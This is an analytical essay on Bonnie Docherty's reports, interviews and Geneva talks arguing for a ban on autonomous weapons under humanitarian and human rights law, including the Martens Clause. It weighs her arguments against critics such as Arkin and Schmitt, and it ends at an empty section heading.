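# Bonnie Docherty's recorded talks and panels on the law of autonomous weapons

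## Docherty, her reports and the recordings that exist

Bonnie Docherty is a lawyer who specializes in disarmament and the protection of civilians in war. She is the senior arms advisor in the Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division of Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organization that investigates abuses worldwide. She also lectures on law at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, where students work on live investigations and campaigns, and directs the clinic's Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative, according to her Human Rights Watch staff biography, *Bonnie Docherty*. Since 2012 she has been the main author of the two institutions' joint reports on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. She has also presented the reports' arguments in interviews, on panels and in statements to diplomats.

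### From cluster munitions to autonomous weapons

Docherty began as a reporter on a local newspaper outside Boston. She recalled in Harvard Gazette's *Fighting for disarmament* (2016) that a ten-day trip to Bosnia with peacekeepers in 1998 deepened her interest in armed conflict. She then went to Harvard Law School and later joined Human Rights Watch, where she started on September 12, 2001. Six months later she was in Afghanistan, documenting the use of cluster munitions. These are bombs or rockets that scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives over an area the size of a football field. Many fail to explode on impact and lie on the ground for years, like landmines.

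She did the same work in Iraq, Lebanon and Georgia, and from 2005 she took students from the Harvard clinic with her. In Lebanon in 2006, she and two students reached the town of Halta two hours after a leftover submunition had killed a 12-year-old boy, who had picked it up to throw at his brother in a game. Evidence of this kind contributed to a campaign for a ban, 15 months of negotiations and, in 2008, a treaty that prohibits cluster munitions. Docherty calls the approach humanitarian disarmament, which aims to end civilian suffering, whereas older arms control aimed at national security.

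As with cluster munitions, Docherty preferred an outright ban on autonomous weapons, but she had to argue for it with different evidence. She had been able to interview victims of cluster munitions and walk through impact sites. In 2016 she told the Gazette that killer robots, the campaigners' name for autonomous weapons, "don't exist yet", so her case against them had to rest on legal analysis and predictions about technology.

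The first report, *Losing Humanity*, came out in November 2012. While Docherty was preparing it, her colleague Mary Wareham was asking many of the experts Docherty consulted whether they would join a coalition, as the two explained in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). Human Rights Watch and other organizations co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2012 and launched it in April 2013. Wareham, its first coordinator, modeled it on the coalitions against landmines and cluster munitions, so that civil society would present governments with a single position.

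### The weapons, the law and the Geneva talks

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, its software takes in data from sensors such as cameras, radar and heat detectors, and identifies a target. The system then fires or releases its payload without an operator reviewing the choice. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) explains that a machine therefore determines where, when and against what it applies force. An ordinary armed drone can fly itself and even select targets, but a person pushes the button, Docherty said in NPR's *Human Rights Watch Raises Concerns Over Autonomous Weapons*, a radio interview from August 2017.

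The boundary is less clear in practice, because missile defense systems and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike, have had some autonomy for years, within limits on their targets, range and running time. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who spoke on the same Future of Life Institute podcast, considered the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radars, an existing autonomous weapon.

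Whether such a system counts depends on the definition, and Docherty's has shifted. In 2016 and 2018 she spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" that choose a target and fire on it without meaningful human control, meaning that no person understands the attack and can direct and limit it. Human Rights Watch now uses the broader wording "without human intervention", which also appears in the introduction to her January 2024 interview, Harvard Gazette's *Human rights specialist lays out legal, ethical problems of military weapons systems*. This wording also covers some weapons that a commander could still control, for instance by confining them to a small area for a few minutes. A call to ban everything it covers is therefore a larger demand than a call to ban only weapons without meaningful human control.

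International humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, consists of treaty and customary rules that limit how parties fight and protect civilians. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. International human rights law is a separate body of rules that covers policing and border control as well as war. Docherty draws on both bodies of law.

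The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons has been the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014, at first informally and later in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is larger than its name suggests; Wareham described a plenary hall with more than 80 countries in it. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign is now called, quotes the group's last mandate, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The GGE finished that work in the early hours of September 5, 2026, and passed the matter to a conference of the member states in November.

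Under the consensus rule, a proposal passes without a vote if no state objects, so one government can block what all the others accept. Human Rights Watch (2025) blames this rule for the lack of results since 2014 and names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have used it most. The rule has also worked in Docherty's favor. At a CCW conference in November 2011, the chair dropped a text on cluster munitions that was weaker than the 2008 ban because there was no consensus for it. She called the outcome "a dramatic victory for us" in Harvard Law School's *HLS clinic assists in effort to prevent the weakening of cluster munitions*.

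Organizations such as Human Rights Watch may speak at GGE meetings, but only states make decisions. Campaigners or a sympathetic government also hold side events, usually lunchtime panels, alongside the official meeting. These are not part of the negotiations, and delegates can choose whether to attend.

### The reports

Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019) names Docherty as principal author of nine joint reports up to August 2018. Forum on the Arms Trade's *Bonnie Docherty* adds four more up to 2022, one of them (*Crunch Time*) with co-authors, and she was lead author of the report of 2025. Each takes up a fairly distinct question:

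- *Losing Humanity* (November 2012): what happens to civilians when a weapon lacks the human qualities that restrain killing?
- *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (April 2013): how strong is the Pentagon's own directive?
- *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (November 2013): why is existing IHL not enough?
- *Shaking the Foundations* (May 2014): what do the weapons threaten under human rights law, including in policing?
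- *Mind the Gap* (April 2015): whom could a court hold responsible for an unlawful killing?
- *Precedent for Preemption* (November 2015): how did states come to ban blinding lasers while the weapon was still in development?
- *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (April 2016): why should people control the choice of targets, and what legal precedent is there for requiring it?
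- *Making the Case* (December 2016): what are the replies to 16 arguments against a ban?
- *Heed the Call* (August 2018): do the weapons violate the Martens Clause, a treaty provision on humanity and public conscience?
- *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (October 2020): what should a treaty contain, and which older treaties offer models?
- *Areas of Alignment* (August 2021): what common ground is there on the content of a treaty?
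- *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (December 2021): why do states need new law, and how can they get it?
- *An Agenda for Action* (November 2022): by what other process could states negotiate?
- *A Hazard to Human Rights* (April 2025): which human rights would the weapons violate, in war and in peacetime?

Up to 2018 the reports mostly argue that there is a problem and that a ban would solve it. From 2020 to 2022 they turn to drafting and diplomacy.

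### The talks and what survives of them

The spoken record is much thinner. The two best recordings are broadcasts. NPR's Scott Simon interviewed Docherty in the studio in August 2017, and the Future of Life Institute interviewed her with Wareham a year later. The second interview runs from 1:03:38 to 1:32:39 in the recording.

The evidence for each of four panels in Geneva is an invitation with a list of speakers: the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Time for Swift Action*, *Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2016), *Ethical Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2018) and *How to Ban Killer Robots, and Why It's Time* (2019). An invitation proves that the organizers announced a talk, but not that anyone recorded it. The evidence for two American university appearances is similarly limited, and neither has a date. Wellesley College's *Bombs Away* lists Docherty as senior clinical instructor, which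 suggests it took place before her promotion in 2017, while her speaker page for Stanford Law School's *SAILS Symposium* gives the title she held afterwards.

The New York side event of May 12, 2025 is better documented. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs offered it online through UN WebTV, and Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* confirms that the panel took place. It names the organizations on the panel but not the individuals, so the evidence that Docherty took part is the announcement two weeks earlier that she would present the report.

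Human Rights Watch also publishes the texts she reads to diplomats, including *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts*, *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting* (2023) and *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The last may well exist on film too, since the UN filmed other GGE sessions that year, including *6th Meeting* (2026) the next day.

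| Date | Place | Title | Format | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016, exact date uncertain | Geneva | Other Areas of International Law | Statement to an informal CCW meeting | Published statement |
| April 13, 2015 | Geneva | Time for Swift Action | CCW side event | Programme only |
| December 14, 2016 | Geneva | Fully Autonomous Weapons: Why Existing Law, Weapons Reviews & Best Practices Are Not Enough | CCW side event | Programme only |
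| August 26, 2017 | NPR studio | Human Rights Watch Raises Concerns Over Autonomous Weapons | Radio interview | Transcript; NPR treats its audio as the authoritative record |
| July 31, 2018 (published) | Podcast | Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate | Joint interview with Wareham | Audio and full transcript |
| August 28, 2018 | Geneva | Ethical Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons | CCW side event | Programme only |
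| November 13, 2019 | Geneva | How to Ban Killer Robots, and Why It's Time | CCW side event | Programme only |
| May 15, 2023 | Geneva | General Statement | Statement to the GGE | Published text |
| May 12, 2025 | New York | A Hazard to Human Rights | UN side event | Programme and a campaign account; livestream on UN WebTV, archived copy unconfirmed |
| September 1, 2026 | Geneva | Statement by Human Rights Watch | Statement to the GGE | Full published text; video likely |
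| Undated, probably before mid-2017 | Wellesley College | Bombs Away: Cluster Munitions, Killer Robots, and Humanitarian Disarmament | Talk | Programme only |
| Undated, after the 2017 promotion | Stanford Law School | SAILS Symposium | Panel on AI and warfare | Programme only |

Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic posts videos of some of its events, but its news page has no video of a talk by Docherty on autonomous weapons. WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, lists a Harvard event with introductory remarks by her, but that event was about the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

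The broadcasts are useful because someone else chose the questions. Simon said that drones can be more selective than soldiers and observe the rules of war better, and asked whether robots could do the same. Docherty replied that a person still makes the final decision with a drone, and that handing that decision to a machine crosses a moral line and risks breaches of the law. She did not say how a robot's conduct would compare with a soldier's. When Simon doubted that states would keep their word, she answered that laws against murder are still worth having even though they do not prevent every murder. When asked to name a single nation in favor of a ban, she said there were 19. When pressed, she conceded that the United States, Russia and China were not among them.

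Docherty's position also changed over the course of the talks. In 2018 she rejected regulation, arguing that its supporters "assume the user will follow all the rules". In September 2026 she urged states to adopt a draft containing both prohibitions and regulations, and said that a prohibition on weapons that target people could wait for the negotiations. The change follows partly from the broader definition, because most supporters of a treaty still want to ban systems that inherently escape meaningful human control and would regulate only the rest. It also seems partly tactical, since any one state in the forum could block the text. The weapons did not exist in 2016, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also refers to growing reports of their use on the battlefield.

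Docherty speaks throughout as an advocate. She addresses the GGE on behalf of an organization that co-founded the campaign, and the subtitle of her first report was *The Case against Killer Robots*. In its invitations, the campaign credits that report with starting the international debate, but it is promoting its own speaker. The longest interview was also friendly. Ariel Conn, who conducted it for the Future of Life Institute, said on the recording that she personally supported a ban, and four weeks later the campaign listed her on the same Geneva panel as Docherty.

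## Whether autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war

Docherty's legal case starts from two rules that protect civilians, distinction and proportionality. The standard wording of both is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Both are also customary law, so they bind states that never joined the protocol, such as the United States.

### The two rules

Under the principle of distinction, parties to a conflict must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and attack only combatants and military objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight may not be attacked either. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must presume that they are.

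Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack that kills more people than anyone foresaw may still have been lawful. Docherty described the test to the Harvard Gazette in 2024 as whether civilian harm is "greater than military advantage". The treaty's word "excessive" is less exact, because lives and military advantage have no common unit.

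### The argument from human judgment

In interviews Docherty gives her argument in a few sentences. Written out, it has four steps:

1. Applying distinction and proportionality takes judgment about the particular situation.
2. People can exercise this judgment because they understand other people.
3. Nobody can program that understanding into a machine.
4. Autonomous weapons would therefore break both rules.

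Docherty gave her fullest spoken version of this argument on the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2018. She said that people weighing an attack draw on "their understanding of another human being, of the mores of a culture", which a robot cannot do. She also told the Gazette that programming would fail because battles produce an infinite number of situations and no programmer can provide for all of them.

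Docherty is more categorical in interviews than in writing. In 2024 she spoke of the "inability" of machines to tell soldiers from civilians. In Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) she wrote of "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties", and in the organization's *Statement on Humanitarian Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) Wareham told diplomats of "serious doubts". The cautious wording is easier to defend, but it supports a weaker conclusion, that the weapons would probably break the rules in many settings.

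Fighters in current wars often wear no uniform, so a soldier has to infer from tone of voice, facial expression and posture whether someone means to attack. *Losing Humanity* illustrates this with a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier recognizes that the mother is afraid and the children are playing, and holds fire. An autonomous weapon might register only a person running toward it and two armed people.

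The example is persuasive about the machine it describes, but a machine could spare the mother without understanding her. It could follow the presumption of civilian status and hold fire unless someone shot first. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may not wait that long. The drawback of such caution is military, because an enemy who learned the rule could walk up to the machine unharmed, and its owners would then be tempted to relax the rule.

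Proportionality is harder to program as a fixed setting. A loitering munition might find a rocket launcher, a lawful target, beside an apartment block, and its software might estimate that a strike would kill four civilians. If the launcher's crew is about to fire on a crowded town, most commanders would not consider those deaths excessive. If the crew has abandoned the launcher with a broken axle, destroying it gains almost nothing and four deaths are excessive. If the launcher will drive onto an empty road in ten minutes, the attacker has to consider waiting, because the protocol also requires feasible precautions.

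Estimating the blast is arithmetic, and militaries already use software for it. Spotting the broken axle takes perception. The launcher's value depends on the wider operation, which the commander knows about but the weapon may have no information about. Whether four deaths are too many for that gain is a value judgment. Docherty's stronger argument is that somebody has to decide what a military gain is worth in lives, and that the answer can change after launch. Her point about infinite situations is weaker, since soldiers also meet situations that no manual lists.

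### Arkin, Schmitt and the weapons reviews

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, disputes the step about programming. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack before the weapon fires. It first applies yes-or-no constraints, such as whether the target is a combatant and whether the orders call for the attack. It then assigns numbers to the target's military value and the likely civilian damage, and permits the shot only if the balance between them is acceptable. In the launcher case, a commander would have to supply the military value in advance and keep it up to date.

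Arkin's larger claim is that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A robot has none of these emotions and can take risks to be sure of a target, because it has no life to protect. Arkin did not think the machines of his day could do better than soldiers, and he supported a moratorium until someone showed that they could. He opposed a permanent ban because it would rule out that improvement.

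Docherty did not respond to this comparison on NPR, but she does in *Mind the Gap*. She accepts that fear and anger would not sway the weapons, but replies that they would also lack compassion, which restrains soldiers from killing. She calls the idea that robots could outperform people "unprovable and unlikely". It may be unlikely, but "unprovable" is too strong, because one could in principle count the civilians harmed by soldiers and by machines in comparable attacks. The result might favor either.

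Michael Schmitt, a military lawyer then at the US Naval War College, replied to *Losing Humanity* in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used it unlawfully. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a specific military target, if its effects are uncontrollable, or if it causes unnecessary suffering. A machine that cannot recognize civilians fails none of these tests when a commander sends it against tanks in an empty desert or warships far out at sea. Sending the same machine into a city would be a crime, but that would not make the weapon unlawful in itself.

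Schmitt is right about current law, and Docherty does not really dispute this. Her answer in *Mind the Gap* is about what armies do with weapons once they own them. She writes that defenders of cluster munitions also used to describe a lone military target in an unpopulated desert, but generally responsible militaries then fired these weapons widely into populated areas. This is a strong precedent, and she documented some of those attacks herself. But if autonomous weapons have lawful uses and the fear is of misuse, existing law does not already forbid them, and states would have to make a new rule.

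Some governments, including Russia and Britain, have argued that no new rule is necessary because states must already review new weapons. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". After a review, a state could in principle approve a weapon for use on the open sea but not in towns.

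Docherty replies in *Making the Case* (2016) that many states carry out no reviews, that the rest apply different standards, and that each state judges its own weapons. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because a review covers the system as it was when tested, and a weapon that keeps learning in the field may behave differently a month later. China came to a similar view of the law. Its own study of existing law raised so many doubts that it saw a need for new rules, according to Wareham in the 2018 podcast.

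The same dispute arose over the draft text in Geneva. In January, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that most of the proposed prohibitions only repeated existing humanitarian law. A state that considers existing law sufficient can sign such a text without changing anything it does.

### What machines can do, and whom the law addresses

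Docherty's argument mixes a prediction about technology with a claim about law. She separated the two in 2024, when she told the Gazette that even if machines learned to tell soldiers from civilians, the proportionality test "requires a human to make an ethical and legal decision".

Docherty's prediction is now dated, because in 2018 she assumed a robot that follows rules written by programmers. Current systems learn from examples, and general-purpose AI models can look at a photograph of a woman chasing children with toy guns and explain what is probably going on. It is no longer safe to say that no machine could interpret such a scene. Doing so reliably in combat is harder, because the weapon may have a small onboard computer, a poor image and only a few seconds, and the enemy may be trying to deceive it.

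Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) takes account of systems that learn and relies on evidence from decision support systems, which suggest targets to human officers. Some of these locate people by their mobile phones, although cell tower data give only a rough position and cannot show who is carrying the phone. Others look for people who share characteristics with known fighters. Both methods can misidentify civilians. The evidence is limited, however, because a person still approved the attacks, so errors cannot be attributed to the machine alone, and because the report gives no error rate for soldiers doing the same job.

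The battlefield record doesn't settle whether autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war either. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the military adoption of AI as a global phenomenon, but adoption doesn't show that the weapons are accurate. The group's *Sweden Should Oppose Killer Robots* (2025) mentions a UN report that loitering munitions "hunted down" fighters in Libya, but states that humans still made the final decisions on specific attacks. If so, there was still no record of fully autonomous attacks from which to work out how often the machines hit civilians. Accuracy also depends on the target. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official on the 2018 podcast, pointed out that a weapon can identify a radar by its signal more accurately than it can identify a fighter without a uniform.

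The legal claim does not depend on any of this. The protocol places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and *Mind the Gap* quotes an authoritative description of proportionality as a matter of "common sense and good faith for military commanders". Schmitt can accept all of that because, in his view, the person who launches the weapon has decided upon the attack and must judge at that moment whether it will stay within the law.

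The disagreement is then about how much one decision can cover. Scharre contrasted a missile that searches one kilometer for a minute with one that searches 1,000 kilometers for eight hours. A person launching the first has a fair idea of what it will hit, but a person launching the second cannot foresee which civilians will be near which targets hours later. The protocol also requires an attacker to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Docherty's claim is convincing for the long search but much less so for the short one, so it supports limits on time and area as much as it supports a ban.

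### Who would answer for an unlawful killing

Docherty argues that if an autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully, a court may have nobody to punish. She calls this the accountability gap. "If nobody could be accountable those weapons should be banned", she said in Vice's *Human Laws Can't Control Killer Robots, New Report Says*. A crime requires an act and a guilty state of mind. A machine can perform the act but cannot form the intention, and punishment would mean nothing to it, so *Mind the Gap* looks for a responsible person among the people around it.

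An operator who deploys the weapon to kill civilians is liable. Liability is harder to establish if the operator sends it against soldiers and it attacks a crowd without warning. Because the operator neither ordered nor foresaw that attack, a prosecutor would have to show that deploying the weapon at all amounted to an intention to attack indiscriminately.

Commanders are legally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Docherty sees an obstacle to applying each part of this rule to autonomous weapons. A machine cannot commit a crime in the full sense, so there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to be responsible for. The commander may also have had no warning, may have been unable to stop a system that acts faster than people can, and cannot punish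 it afterwards.

Programmers rarely intend or foresee a particular killing. A system has many programmers, and each can blame the others or the operator. A victim might sue for negligence, but would need money, technical experts and access to software that the government may treat as secret.

Docherty assesses the manufacturer's liability mainly under US law, reasoning that victims who fail in such a litigious country are unlikely to succeed elsewhere. A US contractor is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew of. Claims arising from combat also fail. After the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, courts dismissed claims against both the government and the maker of the air-defense system. Even without immunity, a victim would have to prove that the weapon was defective, and a civilian's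 death is not enough to prove that because the law of war allows some civilian deaths. A no-fault fund, like those for vaccine injuries, would pay victims without blaming anyone.

Docherty concedes that responsibility "could be assigned relatively easily to the user state", but she wants an individual to face punishment, to deter others and to give victims justice. The gap is therefore limited to criminal punishment and private lawsuits, and one state can still demand reparation from another. That may be of little help to a victim, since US law largely bars foreign civilians from suing over combat abroad.

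Schmitt objects that a human can still be responsible when no human takes part in a particular engagement. Whoever programmed the weapon or sent it can commit a crime in doing so. Docherty answers that calling the machine a weapon instead of a subordinate changes nothing if its user could not foresee the harm. That is true when the harm was unforeseeable, but it is also true of an ordinary missile that malfunctions, and few people call that a gap in the law. Some courts also require less than intention. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case (2003) that a reckless attack on civilians can count as willful.

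Her best reply is that a soldier who murders someone is guilty from the first victim on, whereas a machine could kill several times before a commander is put on notice, and until then nobody is guilty. She leaves open whether one robot's error would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. If they all run the same software, it probably should, and the period without accountability would then be short.

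*A Hazard to Human Rights* adds that deep learning systems are a "black box", so operators could not predict what the weapon would do. This may help the prosecution as much as the defense, because an officer who releases a weapon near civilians knowing its behavior is unpredictable looks reckless.

### Policing and human rights law

The laws of war apply only in armed conflict, but police forces and border guards could also use autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) examined such use under the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. The 2025 report adds peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy.

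Peacetime rules on force are stricter because nobody is a lawful target merely for belonging to a group. A soldier may kill a sleeping enemy combatant, but a police officer may use force only if it is necessary and in proportion to the threat, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Proportionality protects bystanders in war, and in policing it also protects the suspect. Schmitt's empty desert has no counterpart in policing, since everyone the weapon might target has this protection.

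UN principles of 1990 allow officers to fire in self-defense or in defense of others, and urge training in persuasion, negotiation and mediation. A machine has no life to defend, so only danger to others could justify its firing. In a 2025 report, Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a system that could defuse a standoff as a human can. AI can already hold a spoken conversation, so this prediction is less secure than it sounds. Human Rights Watch also worried that a frightened person may not know how to behave in front of an armed robot, and that the robot may mistake that fear for a threat. This problem would remain even if the machine spoke fluently.

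Protests are even harder for autonomous weapons to judge, because peaceful marchers may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons, and they remain peaceful in law when counter-protesters attack them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons against an assembly. It had earlier taken a less absolute position on the right to life in general, opposing such weapons unless their use was shown to conform with that right.

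The evidence on discrimination is uneven. The report cites a test of three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates were at most 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were more than 20 percent in one system and more than 34 percent in the other two. Those figures date from 2018, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that the companies had cut the errors sharply by the following year. A more troubling example is a model that predicted a wheelchair user moving backwards would be moving forwards, and became more confident in the mistake when given more data.

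Privacy is the weakest of the six grounds. The report assumes that developers would need mass surveillance to train and run the weapons, which is plausible for a system that picks out individuals but not for one that looks for radars or tanks. The right to life adds little on the battlefield, because the laws of war determine which killings are arbitrary there, so the human rights argument is open to every doubt about distinction and proportionality.

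UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed speakers from Amnesty International and the International Committee of the Red Cross, among others, for the report's New York panel in May 2025. The panel accompanied a General Assembly meeting. Delegates there could discuss policing more freely than in Geneva, where talks concentrate on war. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a news release on the meeting, records that Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland raised the right to life, and that Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala raised the accountability gap. Officials from 96 countries attended, at least two dozen of them from states outside the CCW.

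## The Martens Clause argument

Docherty argues that even an autonomous weapon that obeyed distinction and proportionality would fail the Martens Clause, an older and vaguer test in humanitarian law that protects people in war where no specific treaty rule does. She led *Heed the Call*, the August 2018 Human Rights Watch report on the clause, which she had previewed at the end of her interview on the Future of Life Institute podcast. The shortest version of the argument is her *Banning ‘Killer Robots’* (2018), which *Arms Control Today* published from her August 29 remarks to the GGE.

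### Origin, wording and argument

Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed the clause to break a deadlock over military occupation at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The great powers wanted a treaty setting out the rights and duties of occupying armies, but smaller states thought the proposed text protected civilians too little. Under Martens's compromise, people who resisted an occupier could still claim the protection of international law in cases the treaty did not cover. That protection came from custom, "the laws of humanity, and the requirements of the public conscience".

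Under the modern version, in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles of international law "in cases not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements". These principles derive from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Geneva Conventions of 1949 had included the clause only in their articles on withdrawal, so that a state leaving the treaties would still have obligations. According to the commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the protocol's drafters moved it to the general principles because no code is complete, and nobody should assume that anything the treaties don't forbid is allowed. The clause is also in the preamble of the CCW, though a preamble creates no binding rules.

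On the podcast, Docherty described the Martens Clause as a provision that "brings ethics into law". She argues that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty specifically covers them. In her view, the weapons violate the principles of humanity because a machine has no compassion and cannot respect human life or dignity. They also violate the dictates of public conscience, she argues, because the public, experts and governments object to them. She concludes that states should ban the weapons before anyone fields them.

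### What the clause can do in law

The rules of distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon, so a government could conclude that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Docherty replies that it covers them only in general terms, since the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have foreseen a robot that chooses its own targets.

The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons supports her on this point. The court invoked the clause even though general humanitarian rules already applied to those weapons. It wrote that the clause's "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted" and that the clause had dealt effectively with rapid changes in military technology.

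The opinion gives her much less support on the clause's legal effect once it applies. The judges cited the clause to confirm that humanitarian law governs nuclear weapons, not as a separate ground for prohibiting them. They could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. If the clause did not settle that question, it is hard to see how it could outlaw an armed drone.

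Lawyers disagree about how much the clause adds. On the narrow reading, it is only a reminder that customary law still binds states on matters that treaties do not cover. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing on the ICRC's law and policy blog in 2017, observed that powerful states tend to prefer this reading. The United States adopted it at the CCW in 2015, telling other members that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", though it accepted that humanity and conscience were relevant to the moral debate.

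On the broad reading, humanity and conscience are sources of law, and a weapon that offends either is illegal even if no state has agreed to give it up. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg used similar language when it called humanity and conscience a "legal yardstick" for cases that specific rules do not cover. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, that where a rule is in doubt, courts should interpret it in the way that best fits humanity and conscience.

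Docherty objects that the narrow reading makes two of the clause's three sources redundant, although lawyers normally assume that every term in a treaty has a meaning. This is a good objection, but it does not establish the broad reading. The clause protects people through "principles of international law" that derive from humanity and conscience, so someone must still show that moral feeling has produced such a principle. States usually show this by signing treaties or behaving consistently out of a sense of obligation. The main military powers have done neither for a prohibition on autonomous weapons.

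### Compassion and dignity

Docherty divides the principles of humanity into humane treatment and respect for life and dignity. Humane treatment requires compassion, which gives people a reason to spare others, and the judgment to know how. She quotes the maxim that capturing an enemy is better than wounding him, and wounding him better than killing him. A machine cannot share another's pain because it has never felt pain itself.

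A prisoner, however, needs decent treatment more than sympathy, and a guard who feels nothing but follows the rules has treated the prisoner humanely. A designer could in principle program a machine to try disabling people before resorting to killing them. Docherty's stronger claim is that emotion makes soldiers do more than the law demands. Her evidence is the conclusion of Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger, that many soldiers would die before they could overcome their resistance to killing. Grossman relies heavily on S.L.A. Marshall's figures for how many American infantrymen did not fire their weapons in the Second World War. Historians have doubted those figures since the 1980s.

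The dignity argument is about how the decision to kill is made, so it would apply even if the weapons were perfectly accurate. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked whether machines should have power over life and death even if they could target properly. He told the CCW that the machines' targets become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Docherty agrees and extends the point to combatants. She can therefore answer Schmitt's example of tanks in an empty desert, because the crews have dignity too, but the argument doesn't cover a weapon that shoots down missiles or destroys an unoccupied radar.

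Older weapons complicate the dignity argument. An artillery crew shelling a map reference 20 kilometers away knows nothing about the individuals there, yet the law permits the attack if it respects distinction and proportionality. Docherty could answer that a person has at least considered whether that attack was necessary at that moment. But an officer who releases an autonomous weapon for one minute against a column in plain view has also considered whether the attack is necessary. The dignity argument, like her argument about judgment, is therefore most convincing against long, unsupervised searches for people.

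If Arkin is right that machines could eventually do better than soldiers, insisting on a human attacker would also lead to civilian deaths that machines would have avoided. Docherty doesn't estimate how many. *Heed the Call* implies that the weapons would still be unacceptable, and many people would agree, though the families of those civilians might not.

### The girl with the goats

Paul Scharre's story about a young girl illustrates compassion better than anything in *Heed the Call*. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* recounts that his Ranger team was looking for Taliban fighters on the Afghan border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six began circling them with a herd of goats. She was reporting their position by radio. Scharre said the laws of war would have allowed the team to shoot her, but that this was not an option for them. He believes a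 robot programmed to follow those laws would have shot her.

His legal premise is roughly right, since the rule on civilians who take a direct part in the fighting has no exception for children. But the law permits an attack on such a person without requiring it. An army could order its robots never to fire on children, just as commanders already give soldiers rules stricter than the law. A robot operating alone could also hold its fire without risking a soldier's life, because nobody would die if the Taliban found it.

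The story is then mainly an argument for good orders. Scharre replies by asking how anyone would write those orders ahead of time. An order about children would not protect an old man whom fighters had forced to carry the radio. Soldiers can recognize such a case without instructions. An AI model trained on human writing might recognize it too, but an army using it would be relying on a moral response that the army had never tested in that situation.

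The girl's story gives little support to the Martens Clause argument, because the clause fills gaps in treaty law, and treaty law already covers her case. She survived because the law left the soldiers a choice and they chose well.

### Measuring the public conscience

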